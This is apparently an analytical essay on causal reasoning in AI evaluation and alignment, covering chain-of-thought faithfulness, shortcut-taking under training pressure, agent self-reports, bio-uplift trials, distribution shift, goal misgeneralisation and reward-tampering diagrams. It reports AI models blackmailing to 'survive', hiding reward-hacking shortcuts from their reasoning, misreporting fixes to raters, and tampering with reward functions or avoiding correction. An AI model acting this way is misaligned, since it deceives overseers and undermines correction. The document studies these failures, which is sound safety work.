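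The problem is slightly different if reviewers investigate actions only after the agent has carried them out. An investigation doesn't change what the action did, so this is selection bias, like the satisfaction survey with silent users. Medical researchers have long called this verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how it can distort a model that predicts heart disease from electrocardiograms. If a patient's electrocardiogram looks normal, a doctor may order further tests only because something else is alarming. The patients with normal electrocardiograms who get tested are then unusually ill, and a model trained on them can learn to treat a normal trace as a sign of danger. An automatic reviewer might similarly learn to treat innocuous-looking transcripts as suspicious if people investigated those only after a complaint.

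The company can answer part of its question with a randomised trial, despite the missing outcomes. D'Amour explains a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues about trials in which some human decision-makers get advice from an AI system and others don't. Suppose that, per 1,000 requests, reviewers without advice approve 59 harmful deletions and 521 harmless ones, and reviewers with advice approve 40 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. The advice prevents 19 harmful deletions and causes 21 unnecessary blocks. The company can work out the second number without knowing how many requests were harmless, because randomisation makes that total the same in both groups, on average. The 21 harmless requests missing from the advised group's approvals must therefore be among its blocks. This assumes that a deletion does the same damage whoever approved it.

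The trial can't do this for an AI system that decides alone. If, out of every 1,000 requests, the system would approve 150 that people blocked, the estimate of the harm it would do is uncertain by 15 percentage points. Comparing lenient and strict reviewers can help. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the assignment of cases to people as an instrument, because it affects which cases get approved but need not be related to the outcome in any other way. If the company assigns requests at random and its most lenient reviewer approves 95% of them, that reviewer's record gives the harm rate to within 5 points. A company that oversees software agents can also run a random sample of the blocked actions on a copy of the system and see what happens, which a court or a bank can't do.

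### Does the written reasoning influence the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This is less useful if the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Whether it does is a causal question, and *Project Ariadne* (2026) tests it with an intervention. It replaces step k of the reasoning with a contradictory step, written do(s_k = s'_k), lets the model continue from there, and compares the new answer with the original.

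Nothing confounds this experiment, because the researcher chooses the edit and holds the prompt and the earlier text fixed. The researcher can also rerun the model a thousand times. The hard part is deciding which intervention corresponds to the question, since several might, just as "gaining weight" could mean several different treatments.

One problem is that models may not react normally to sentences they would never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone or expose private information. They tried to discourage this by inserting sentences into the model's reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by hand or borrowed from another model had little effect on the final decision. When the researchers had the model generate many next sentences and picked ones with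 the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the behaviour disappeared. The comparison is imperfect because a sentence the model writes to express doubt may also introduce something else, such as another plan.

Models also restate ideas that someone has deleted from their reasoning. Macar and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite its reasoning each time the idea reappeared, until it no longer did. They used this method to test whether models blackmail people to survive, as lines like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" suggest. In all four models they tested, such sentences were easy to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences that set out a plan changed it more. This is good evidence that the statements about survival don't cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence that the survival motive doesn't,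 because a motive might affect the decision without appearing in the text.

Another difficulty is that editing a model's written reasoning and editing the computation behind it are different interventions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared the two on puzzles in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, had to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented words and state each link. When they changed a link in the text, the model gave the answer implied by the new link 88% of the time. They then left the text alone and overwrote the model's activations at that link with activations from a run where the link was different. This changed the answer as predicted 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they overwrote activations at a random place.

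Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the stated steps matter. They may be right, but overwriting activations probably also misses some of the steps' influence. Overwriting the activations for the original fact in the prompt, on which the answer plainly depends, worked only 83% of the time. More worryingly, a smaller model's success rate under overwriting fell from 68% for chains of two facts to 30% for chains of six, so its written steps seemed to matter less as the puzzles got harder. All these results come from two small models solving artificial puzzles.

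Researchers who skip the intervention can easily draw the wrong conclusion. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features meant to correspond to concepts. They compared the concepts active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. The overlap was generally high, but it barely predicted whether the shared concepts affected the answer. Cases with above-average overlap had a large causal effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the concepts that did affect the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

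Even reasoning that influences a model's answer can leave out the reason for that answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as that a professor favours answer B. They selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and copied the beginning of it into a prompt that contained no hint. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Some of this is expected, because reasoning that ended at B tends to lead there again. But the hint also changed the reasoning in general, and the word "Wait", with which models often start to reconsider, appeared 30% less often. A hint can therefore affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it, so a developer who checks the reasoning for mentions of such influences needs to know whether it includes them, as well as whether it affects the answer.

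### Penalising the warning sign

Suppose a model often mentions the shortcuts it takes, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. These mentions are a useful indicator of shortcuts. A developer might want to penalise the mentions in training, hoping to get fewer shortcuts.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a finding from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, the grader could see the model's written reasoning, which put direct training pressure on that reasoning. Wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

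If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the figures would look like this for a model that started with 100:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

A developer who counted only admitted shortcuts would see a modest improvement, even though the actual number of shortcuts rose by a quarter. The 61% figure makes the improvement look even larger because it measures how often certain words appear, not the number of admitted shortcuts.

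A shortcut causes a mention, and the penalty acts on the mention. Training can reduce mentions by reducing shortcuts or by weakening the link between the two, and both lower the penalty equally. Before training, the developer could have measured exactly how often a shortcut goes with a mention. That measurement stopped being correct because the intervention changed how mentions come about, not because of a confounder. This resembles the causal kind of Goodhart's law, except that training pushed the indicator down instead of up.

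Whether the pressure on the reasoning caused the change is a separate question, which one of Google's comparisons helps to answer. In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This comparison is close to an experiment, but with only one run of each kind, chance differences between runs could account for part of the gap. The practical remedy is to keep at least one measure of shortcuts out of training. Google could detect the rise only because it also examined the solutions.

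### Raters who cannot see everything

People who rate an agent's work often see only its final report. Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed 900 of 1,000 software bugs, but has fixed only 600. Raters who don't run the code approve the 900 reports that claim a fix. Even if a developer assigned reports to raters at random, recorded everything about the raters and collected ten times as many ratings, approval would still be 90%.

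Approval is the wrong label because raters can't see the state of the code, so it doesn't influence their ratings. For the same reason, the state of the code isn't a hidden confounder, which would have to affect the rating. Reading the agent's reasoning may not help. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, finds that models often write little more than that they will now summarise what they did, then misreport it without any sign of a plan to deceive.

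No one can detect the error from the ratings alone. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point about diagnoses. If doctors record a disease less often in one group of patients, the records alone can't show whether those patients are healthier or the doctors miss more cases. Finding out may take a planned experiment or another measure of health. For the agent, the developer could choose 100 reports at random and have someone run the code. Finding about 60 working fixes would put the true rate at roughly 50% to 70%, enough to show that 90% is wrong. This is ordinary measurement, and a causal diagram would add at most a reminder that the report and the code are separate variables.

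### Does access to a model make a novice more capable?

Governments and AI companies want to know whether language models could help untrained people make biological weapons. Comparing people who use a model with people who don't would be misleading, because those who choose to use one may already be more determined or more skilled. This confounding is the reason to run a randomised trial.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them.

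The trial's main weakness is low statistical power. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A larger trial would narrow that range, which is compatible with both slight harm and substantial benefit.

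Randomisation protects only some comparisons within a trial from confounding. In the group with access, people who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relation between use and success, but nobody randomised how much people used the models. People who were struggling may have asked the models for more help, which would hide a benefit.

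Another example is attendance. Among everyone assigned, 69% of people with the models and 55% of those without succeeded in growing cells, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 62%, a significant difference. But having a model might affect who keeps attending, so the second comparison is not fully randomised. The bias is probably small, since 13 people dropped out of the analysis in one group and 12 in the other.

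Separate results for each task need even more care. Participants chose what to work on, and had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus. If the models helped weaker participants grow cells, more of them would go on to try producing a virus, and the success rate among those who tried would understate the models' benefit. Comparing everyone assigned to each group avoids this, but the result then includes the models' effect on all the earlier steps.

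Even a perfect version of the trial would have measured only the effect of mid-2025 models on people with four hours of training in using them. Policymakers now need to know the effect of later models, which the trial didn't test. They can repeat the experiment or make an assumption about how the effect grows with capability, but that assumption would be mostly guesswork.

### Does safety training explain why some models cheat less?

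*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports on tests in which the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A comparison like this is a good experiment for a customer choosing a model. The tester gives every model the same tasks, so the difference in cheating is the effect of using one model instead of another, at least on tasks of that kind.

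It is tempting to go further and credit the companies' safety training. That is a different estimand, and nobody randomised it. The company that decides how much safety training to do also decides how large the model is and what data it learns from. Suppose that large models cheat on 5% of tasks because they can usually solve them honestly, that small models cheat on 25%, and that safety training makes no difference:

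| | Large models | Small models | Average cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensive safety training | 8 | 2 | 9% |
| Little safety training | 2 | 8 | 21% |

Safety training appears to cut cheating by more than half. Comparing models of the same size would correct for differences in size, but real models also differ in their data, general capability and much else that companies don't publish. A few dozen models from a handful of companies may not include any two that differ only in their safety training.

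The same caution applies to patterns across models. *why do models task game* reports that models which cheat more on long tasks also make up more answers to impossible questions, such as ones about software that doesn't exist. The paper suggests that this may reflect a general tendency to bluff, but notes that a common cause, such as the developer's priorities, could also explain it.

A developer can answer this question for its own models by training several copies from the same starting point, some with the safety training and some without, and testing them all. It can also study a single training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure how much each training pressure contributes to a trait becoming more or less common during reinforcement learning. Within one run the developer and the starting model stay the same, so neither can confound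 the result. Outsiders can't do either with a finished model unless the developer gives them access to the training process or publishes the copies it would normally throw away.

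## Does coping with changed conditions require causal knowledge?

A system that did well in tests may later encounter different users, tasks or software. Researchers call this distribution shift, and many believe a system can cope with it only if it has causal knowledge. This could mean that developers need causal methods to build robust systems, or that any system that copes must have acquired causal knowledge somehow. The second claim has much better support.

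### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write x for the features a model sees and y for the outcome it predicts. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays fixed. Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays fixed. Concept shift is any change in p(y | x).

Suppose a filter estimates whether requests to a chatbot are harmful. In its training data, 20% of requests are harmful. The word "exploit" appears in 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. So of 1,000 requests, 200 contain the word, and 160 of those (80%) are harmful. Of the 800 without it, 40 (5%) are harmful.

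A new customer's requests contain the word 42.5% of the time, but nobody has labelled them. If this is covariate shift, the developer can reweight the training data, counting each request with the word 0.425 / 0.2 = 2.125 times and each request without it 0.575 / 0.8 = 0.72 times. If it is label shift, the developer works out what share of requests must be harmful for the word to be this common. That share is one half, because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425.

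| Assumption | Harmful, among all requests | Harmful, among requests with the word |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 37% | 80% |
| Label shift | 50% | 94% |

Neither calculation needs a causal diagram, even though Shpitser counted covariate shift as causal. But the unlabelled requests fit both assumptions, so the developer usually has to choose between them based on a belief about how the requests arose. If the customer has attracted more attackers, who phrase their requests as attackers always have, label shift is the right assumption. If the customer is a security company whose staff use the word innocently, both assumptions are wrong. The developer could also label a few hundred of the new requests, which would show which assumption holds, if either does, without any causal argument.

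Transportability analysis makes such beliefs explicit. The analyst draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose mechanism might differ between the old and new settings. The diagram implies which quantities carry over. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) gives covariate shift as a simple case. Only x is marked, x causes y, and nothing hidden influences both, so p(y | x) carries over. The paper's method also handles cases where the diagram and the data don't determine how well a model will do in the new setting, by computing the worst performance compatible with both.

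### The worst case

Causal features have a guarantee that other features lack. Suppose a model predicts the severity of an infection, y, from the dose of bacteria, x, which causes it, and from a thermometer reading, t, which results from it:

y = x + e

t = y + f

Here e and f are independent noise, each with variance 1. A model that uses only the dose has an average squared error of 1. The best model for the training data averages the two features, (x + t) / 2, and has an error of 0.5.

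Now the hospital buys thermometers that read k units too high. The dose model's error stays at 1, because a new thermometer doesn't change how bacteria make people ill. The other model's error becomes 0.5 + k²/4, which can grow without limit. More generally, the causal predictor is the function f that minimises

max over Q of E_Q[loss(y, f(x))]

where x now stands for all the features and Q ranges over every distribution that someone could create by intervening on them. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, spell out what this requires. The features must include all the causes of y, the mechanism that produces y must stay the same, and the new setting must differ from the old only through interventions on the features.

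The guarantee also holds only if the interventions can be arbitrarily large. If the hospital knows that its thermometers are off by at most k units, it can give them less weight without ignoring them. The prediction x + w(t − x) has an error of (1 − w)² + w² + w²k², which is smallest when w = 1 / (2 + k²).

| Largest thermometer error, k | Both features, equal weight | Dose only | Best compromise |
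|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 25.50 | 1 | 0.99 |

The causal model beats the ordinary one only when the thermometers are more than about 1.4 units off, and it never beats the compromise. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) turns this idea into a general method. It uses variables from outside the system, such as which hospital a record came from, and a setting that moves the answer from ordinary regression towards a standard causal estimate. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) explains that each value of the setting protects against a specific class of shifts. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, the causal function is the best choice in the worst case if interventions can make the features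 vary without limit in every direction.

Even with a correct causal diagram, predicting an outcome from only its causes can be a mistake. Jalaldoust and colleagues compare three classifiers in an artificial example with two training domains and a target domain. The first uses only the direct causes of the outcome and is wrong 20% of the time in all three domains. The second adds a feature that works very well in training, but its error rises from 1% in one training domain to 49% in the target. The third uses a single feature that is an effect of the outcome, and its error never exceeds 5% because the mechanism behind that feature doesn't change. In this example, it helps to know which mechanisms will change, which is different from knowing which features are causes.

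### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can cope with enough shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of it, regardless of how the agent was designed or trained. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent bets on whether a lawn will be wet. It can't see the lawn or the sprinkler, but we tell it that somebody will dry the lawn with probability q and otherwise turn on the sprinkler. The agent bets on "wet" when q is low and "dry" when q is high. If it switches when q passes 37.5%, it is acting as though the sprinkler wets the lawn 80% of the time, because the sprinkler is then turned on with probability 62.5%, and 62.5% × 80% = 50%, which makes the two bets equally good. If the agent always makes the best possible bet, 80% must be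 the true figure. By repeating this with other interventions, including ones on variables further back, such as the sprinkler's timer, an observer can recover the causal diagram and the probabilities for everything that influences the payoff.

A slightly suboptimal agent reveals an approximate causal model, which may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with a good causal model can find good decisions under any of these shifts.

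The theorem implies that coping with every covariate shift and every label shift, even given which has occurred, requires knowing whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features. In general, the joint distribution p(x, y) doesn't determine this. If the training data don't determine it either, no training method can guarantee that the filter will cope with all such shifts.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must do well under every "local" intervention on every variable in the environment, such as fixing the variable or adding a constant to it, and under random mixtures of these interventions. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not change any part of the environment that affects the payoff. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this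 last restriction, which had excluded most robots and software agents. Coping with only a few shifts probably requires only part of a causal model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) suggests that different abilities require different degrees of causal knowledge.

The agent is also told which intervention has taken place. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, criticises this as unnatural, since real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt anticipate this objection, arguing that being told makes the task easier, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. That seems right, although it also means fewer real agents will meet the theorem's conditions.

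The post's other objection is to the phrase "world model", because the theorem concerns only behaviour. A table listing the best bet for every possible intervention would satisfy the theorem, even though nothing in the table has to resemble a causal diagram. Similarly, economists can deduce a utility function from someone's choices without showing that the person calculates utilities.

So the theorem doesn't imply that developers should supply a causal graph or use a causal training method. Whether either helps is an empirical question. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models that had an explicit causal graph with models that didn't. The graph made no direct difference when the models could observe everything, but it helped when they could observe only part of the environment or when its layout changed.

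### Causal features on real data

Nastl and Hardt tested causal features on 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment, education and voting. For each task, they trained models in some domains and tested them in others. They sorted the features using existing research. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes, and high blood pressure and heart disease as effects. They labeled obesity "arguably causal" because it contributes to diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.

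In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both old and new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models restricted to the clear causes often did little more than predict the more common outcome. In the five tasks where some features were effects of the outcome, adding them to the causes always improved accuracy in new domains. Special causal training methods, which could be tried on eight tasks, did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

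Some of this is unsurprising, because the causal set for deaths in hospital contained only 5 of the 7,491 features, and a model with so little information will do badly anywhere. The broader, arguably causal set is a fairer comparison, and the differences with that set were often small. But if causal features had the advantage many researchers expect, the broader set should have done better somewhere, and it never clearly did.

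Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the study didn't meet the conditions of the theory. In the three datasets they examined, many of the features classed as causal had the largest concept shifts. In the income prediction task, for example, place of birth and race related to income very differently across domains. Many of the non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the classification was wrong or that unrecorded confounders were at work.

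They also construct a case where the causal feature wins, with data from the equation

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

where x is the causal feature and r stands for the others. In training s = 1. If s is still 1 in the test, the model with all the features does better, and if s = −1, the model with only x does better. We can work out where the change happens by taking a single r that is unrelated to x, with b and all the variances equal to 1. The full model then has an error of 1 + (1 − s)² and the causal one has an error of 1 + s². They are equal at s = 0.5, so dropping r pays once its relation to y has lost more than half its strength. (As written, the equation makes r a cause of y as well. The experiment therefore shows the danger of relying on any relation that reverses, causal or not.)

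The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that its assumptions often hold in data like theirs. Machlanski and colleagues agree that the assumptions failed in that data.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) suggests that extra features help because hidden confounders become more or less common from one domain to another. In the chatbot trial, for example, 50% of users approved of technical answers, but in the schools, which have fewer experts, only 32% would. A model given only the style of the answer, which does affect approval, will predict 50% for the schools. If experts use jargon in their prompts and novices don't, a model that is also given the jargon will predict 32%. Jargon doesn't cause approval, but it indicates expertise, a cause that is missing from the data.

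The remedy for this kind of shift is therefore to add information rather than remove features. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Reddy and colleagues conclude that predictors tailored to each value of the confounder do better than methods that look for one relation that holds everywhere.

Reddy and colleagues have weaker evidence that hidden confounding explains the real datasets. They found every kind of shift in all eight datasets they measured, but a change in the rules for food stamps would alter who receives them even without a confounder. Some of the measurements also can't be right. They measure concept shift as the information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known. They report about 2.1 for food stamps, but a yes-or-no outcome can carry at most 1 bit. Their other three figures for that dataset imply about 0.05.

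Even relations established by experiment can vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but did much less in California. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) examined this more systematically, using 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted the result at one from the data at the other, after reweighting participants by characteristics such as age, gender, education and political ideology. The true results fell outside the predicted ranges too often, so these characteristics didn't account for all the differences between sites.

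More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found that the shift that reweighting missed was often smaller, on a standardised scale, than the shift in participants' recorded characteristics. An analyst can therefore use the shift in recorded characteristics to judge how much to widen the predicted range. The researchers limit this claim to settings like theirs, where every laboratory was trying to run the same study. It might fail if one laboratory recruited students and another recruited only middle-aged people.

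### When causal features win

Differences between states or hospitals mostly involve different people and different unrecorded circumstances. Extra features help with both. Nastl and Hardt observe that if domains are merely reweighted versions of one another, the best predictor in one is the best in all of them. (This holds if the weights depend only on the features. Label shift can change the best predictor.)

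Causal features have the advantage when an intervention breaks the link between the other features and the outcome. Pichler and Hartig (2023), in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?*, simulated such a case. They trained models to predict lung cancer from observational data on smoking, diet and lung volume, where lung volume was an effect of other variables and not a cause of cancer. Models with all three features predicted best on more data of the same kind, but models without lung volume predicted best in a simulated randomised trial, where the old correlations no longer held.

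The break also has to be large, as with thermometers more than 1.4 units off, and the data must include most of the causes. Training a policy against a reward model can produce very large breaks, because the policy keeps increasing whatever raises its score. Evidence from hospitals and state benefits may therefore understate the value of causal features for reward models. But a developer still has to find out which features are causal. Ratings of the policy's new texts would help with that and also reduce the shift.

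### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also remain competent in new conditions while pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The standard example uses CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

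In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on these levels and then placed the coin randomly. The agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that such an agent got the coin in 59% of test levels, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. It mostly got the coin when the coin happened to be in its way.

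This is underdetermination, caused by a complete lack of overlap. The rule for building levels puts the coin at the end of the level, so an agent could play such levels forever without finding one in which "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned different rewards. This shared placement isn't confounding, because the agent chose its own actions from what it saw on the screen, and nothing hidden influenced both those actions and the reward. The agent learned correctly that running right earns a reward in levels like these. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) defines the general problem in much the same way: two versions of a model both do well on the training data but behave differently in the test, and the details of training determine which one the developer gets.

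Langosco and colleagues then found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. If an agent that runs to the end still hits a randomly placed coin about 56% of the time, it misses the reward in only about 9 of every 1,000 training levels, yet this was enough to produce the improvement. Moving the coin is an intervention, but it helped by supplying cases in which the two goals conflict, since there was no confounder to remove.

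More variety doesn't always work so quickly. In a similar experiment with a mouse in a maze, the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers instead varied its position within a region around that corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

Sometimes an agent learns the wrong goal even though its training data contain enough information to identify the right one. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which agents collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step games, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although they had never been rewarded for collecting one. Agents trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem. The 25-step games did contain enough information to distinguish collecting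 shields for protection from collecting them as a goal in itself, so the failure resembles that of the driving program that relied on the dashboard light.

Language models can make similar mistakes after seeing only a few examples. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten worked examples of sums such as j + o − 6. Each had exactly two unknown values, which the model had to get from the user. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it output the question "What's 6?"

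A causal diagram with an arrow from the coin to the reward would rule out the wrong goal in CoinRun. But the designer would have to draw it, and a designer who knows that the coin causes the reward can just move some coins in the training levels. A better causal model of the game would not necessarily help the agent either, because it could understand perfectly how the game works and still head for the end of the level. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes a known payoff and concerns what the agent must know about the world to achieve it.

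### Would more data cure causal confusion?

In 2022, some alignment researchers argued that scaling up language models would not be enough to make them robust. The models learned mostly by reducing their average prediction error on fixed collections of text. The researchers expected such models to remain "causally confused" however much text they were trained on, and to fail when developers used them to make decisions.

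The argument relies on hidden variables. The shop that charges more for cold drinks on warm days is in a town where half of all days are warm, and 65% of its shoppers choose one when it costs £3. If the shoppers and the pricing rule are the same elsewhere, the figure will be 69% in a town where nine days in ten are warm and 45% where only one in ten is. A model given only prices will learn an average over the towns in its data, and adding more towns will change that average but won't make it right for each town.

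If each record is labelled with its town, the model can learn the correct figure for each town. This solves the forecasting problem, which is a concept shift. But the shop still can't use the model to predict the effect of raising its price, because temperature confounds that effect within every town.

Both parts of the argument are weaker for real text. A document usually contains clues about where and when it was written, so much of what the argument treats as hidden is partly visible. Text also contains explanations of causes and reports of experiments. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what a learner can infer from observing prices and sales, but a language model can also learn from reports of what happened when shops changed their prices.

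Later models are not a clean test of the prediction, because developers have since trained many of them extensively on the results of their own actions, as with o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers thought that further training might fix the confusion but were unsure how much it would take. Models trained this way now carry out long software tasks in which each step depends on what they did earlier. So causal confusion hasn't prevented the overall approach from producing capable agents, though this doesn't show what training on text alone would have achieved. Narrower failures remain, such as reward models that do much worse when the correlations between features change.

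Some recent misbehaviour probably doesn't come from causal confusion, though it looks as if it does. When the model in Google's small training run took shortcuts, it usually wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. In those cases it could evidently distinguish passing the tests from solving the problem, so teaching it more about causes would be unlikely to stop the shortcuts.

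## What do causal diagrams of incentives add when nothing is estimated?

A developer can sometimes tell before training whether a setup will reward a system for the wrong behaviour. One way is to draw a causal diagram of the setup and look for routes by which the system's choices could raise its reward.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams, which have three kinds of node. Decision nodes are things the agent chooses, utility nodes are things it is trained to maximise, and chance nodes are everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Every other arrow shows that one variable may affect another.

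In one of their examples, a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the reader's opinions, which affect later clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → opinions → clicks

The second path matters because a theorem in the paper shows that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The recommender may therefore have an incentive to change readers' opinions, perhaps because angry readers click more predictably. Changing the opinions readers held before they arrived would also raise its utility, but no path leads from its posts to those opinions, so the diagram allows no incentive to control them.

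Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the reader's original opinions. Changing the reader's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the second path disappears.

### A reward-tampering diagram

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, such as the program that calculates it. It differs from exploiting a flawed reward model, where the agent does not change the model but finds answers that the model scores too highly.

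*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the reward function initially gives +1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond by mistake. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also flip the sign of either reward itself by standing on a particular square.

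Write A1 for the agent's first action, S2 for the positions of the objects afterwards, F2 for the reward function then in force, and R2 for the reward. The diagram contains two paths:

A1 → S2 → R2

A1 → F2 → R2

On the first path, the agent earns its reward by moving objects, as intended, and the second path is tampering. An ordinary reinforcement learner earns the most reward by setting both numbers to +1 and bringing in every object.

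The remedy is to have the agent score future states with the reward function it has now, F1. Its action can't change F1, which is already fixed, so the arrow from F2 to R2 disappears. But another path appears over a longer period:

A1 → F2 → A2 → S3 → R3

A new reward function would change the agent's next action, A2, and therefore the positions that F1 scores. An agent that takes this into account has an incentive to protect F1 from correction. A second change, making the agent plan as if it will always use F1, removes that incentive. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding the user or seeking a correction.

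The grid has two rocks and one diamond, so the three designs lead to these results:

| Reward function used to score the future | What the agent does | Diamonds minus rocks |
|---|---|---|
| Whichever is in force at the time | Sets both numbers to +1 and brings in everything | −1 |
| The current one, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | −2 |
| The current one, ignoring later changes | Passes the user, is corrected, and brings in the diamond | 1 |

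The last design assumes that rewards depend only on the positions of the objects, and that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The second assumption would fail if other agents could read the reward function, since changing it might then persuade them to cooperate. Everitt and colleagues remark that such assumptions are easy to miss without careful causal modelling.

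### Causal modelling without causal inference

The designer can draw the rocks-and-diamonds diagram without data, because the designer wrote the program and knows that standing on a certain square changes the reward function. Shpitser's criterion compares the distribution that produced the data with the one we care about, so it doesn't apply here. Under the test for alignment problems, this counts as reasoning from a known structure.

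Such reasoning is still useful, and designers can do it before the system exists. If a path is missing, the corresponding incentive is absent whatever the probabilities are and however capable the agent becomes. Without numbers, though, the diagram can't show which of two incentives is stronger. Its conclusions also depend on the accuracy of the designer's knowledge. The arrow from the agent's action to its reward function follows from the code, but the arrow from posts to opinions is a claim about people that somebody would have to check.

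A common objection is that a trained system need not follow the incentives in the diagram. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the end of the level when the reward was elsewhere. The reward-tampering paper replies that a diagram can show only that an incentive is absent, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. The paper also covers only what the reward encourages, and says the analysis should matter mainly for systems capable enough to exploit the opportunities.

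This answers half of the objection. A system that has an incentive to tamper but doesn't do so is not a counterexample. However, a system without the incentive might still tamper, either as a side effect or because it learned a goal that differs from its reward. Removing the path is worthwhile because it removes a reason for tampering that would otherwise persist as systems improve, but the developer still has to test what the system does.

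### When the remedy needs an estimate

The remedy for the recommender depends on predicting what readers would click if earlier posts had not changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues warn that this prediction must not include the effect of those posts, but ordinary click records come from people who have already read them. The diagram shows that the designer needs this prediction, but the designer still has to estimate it from data.

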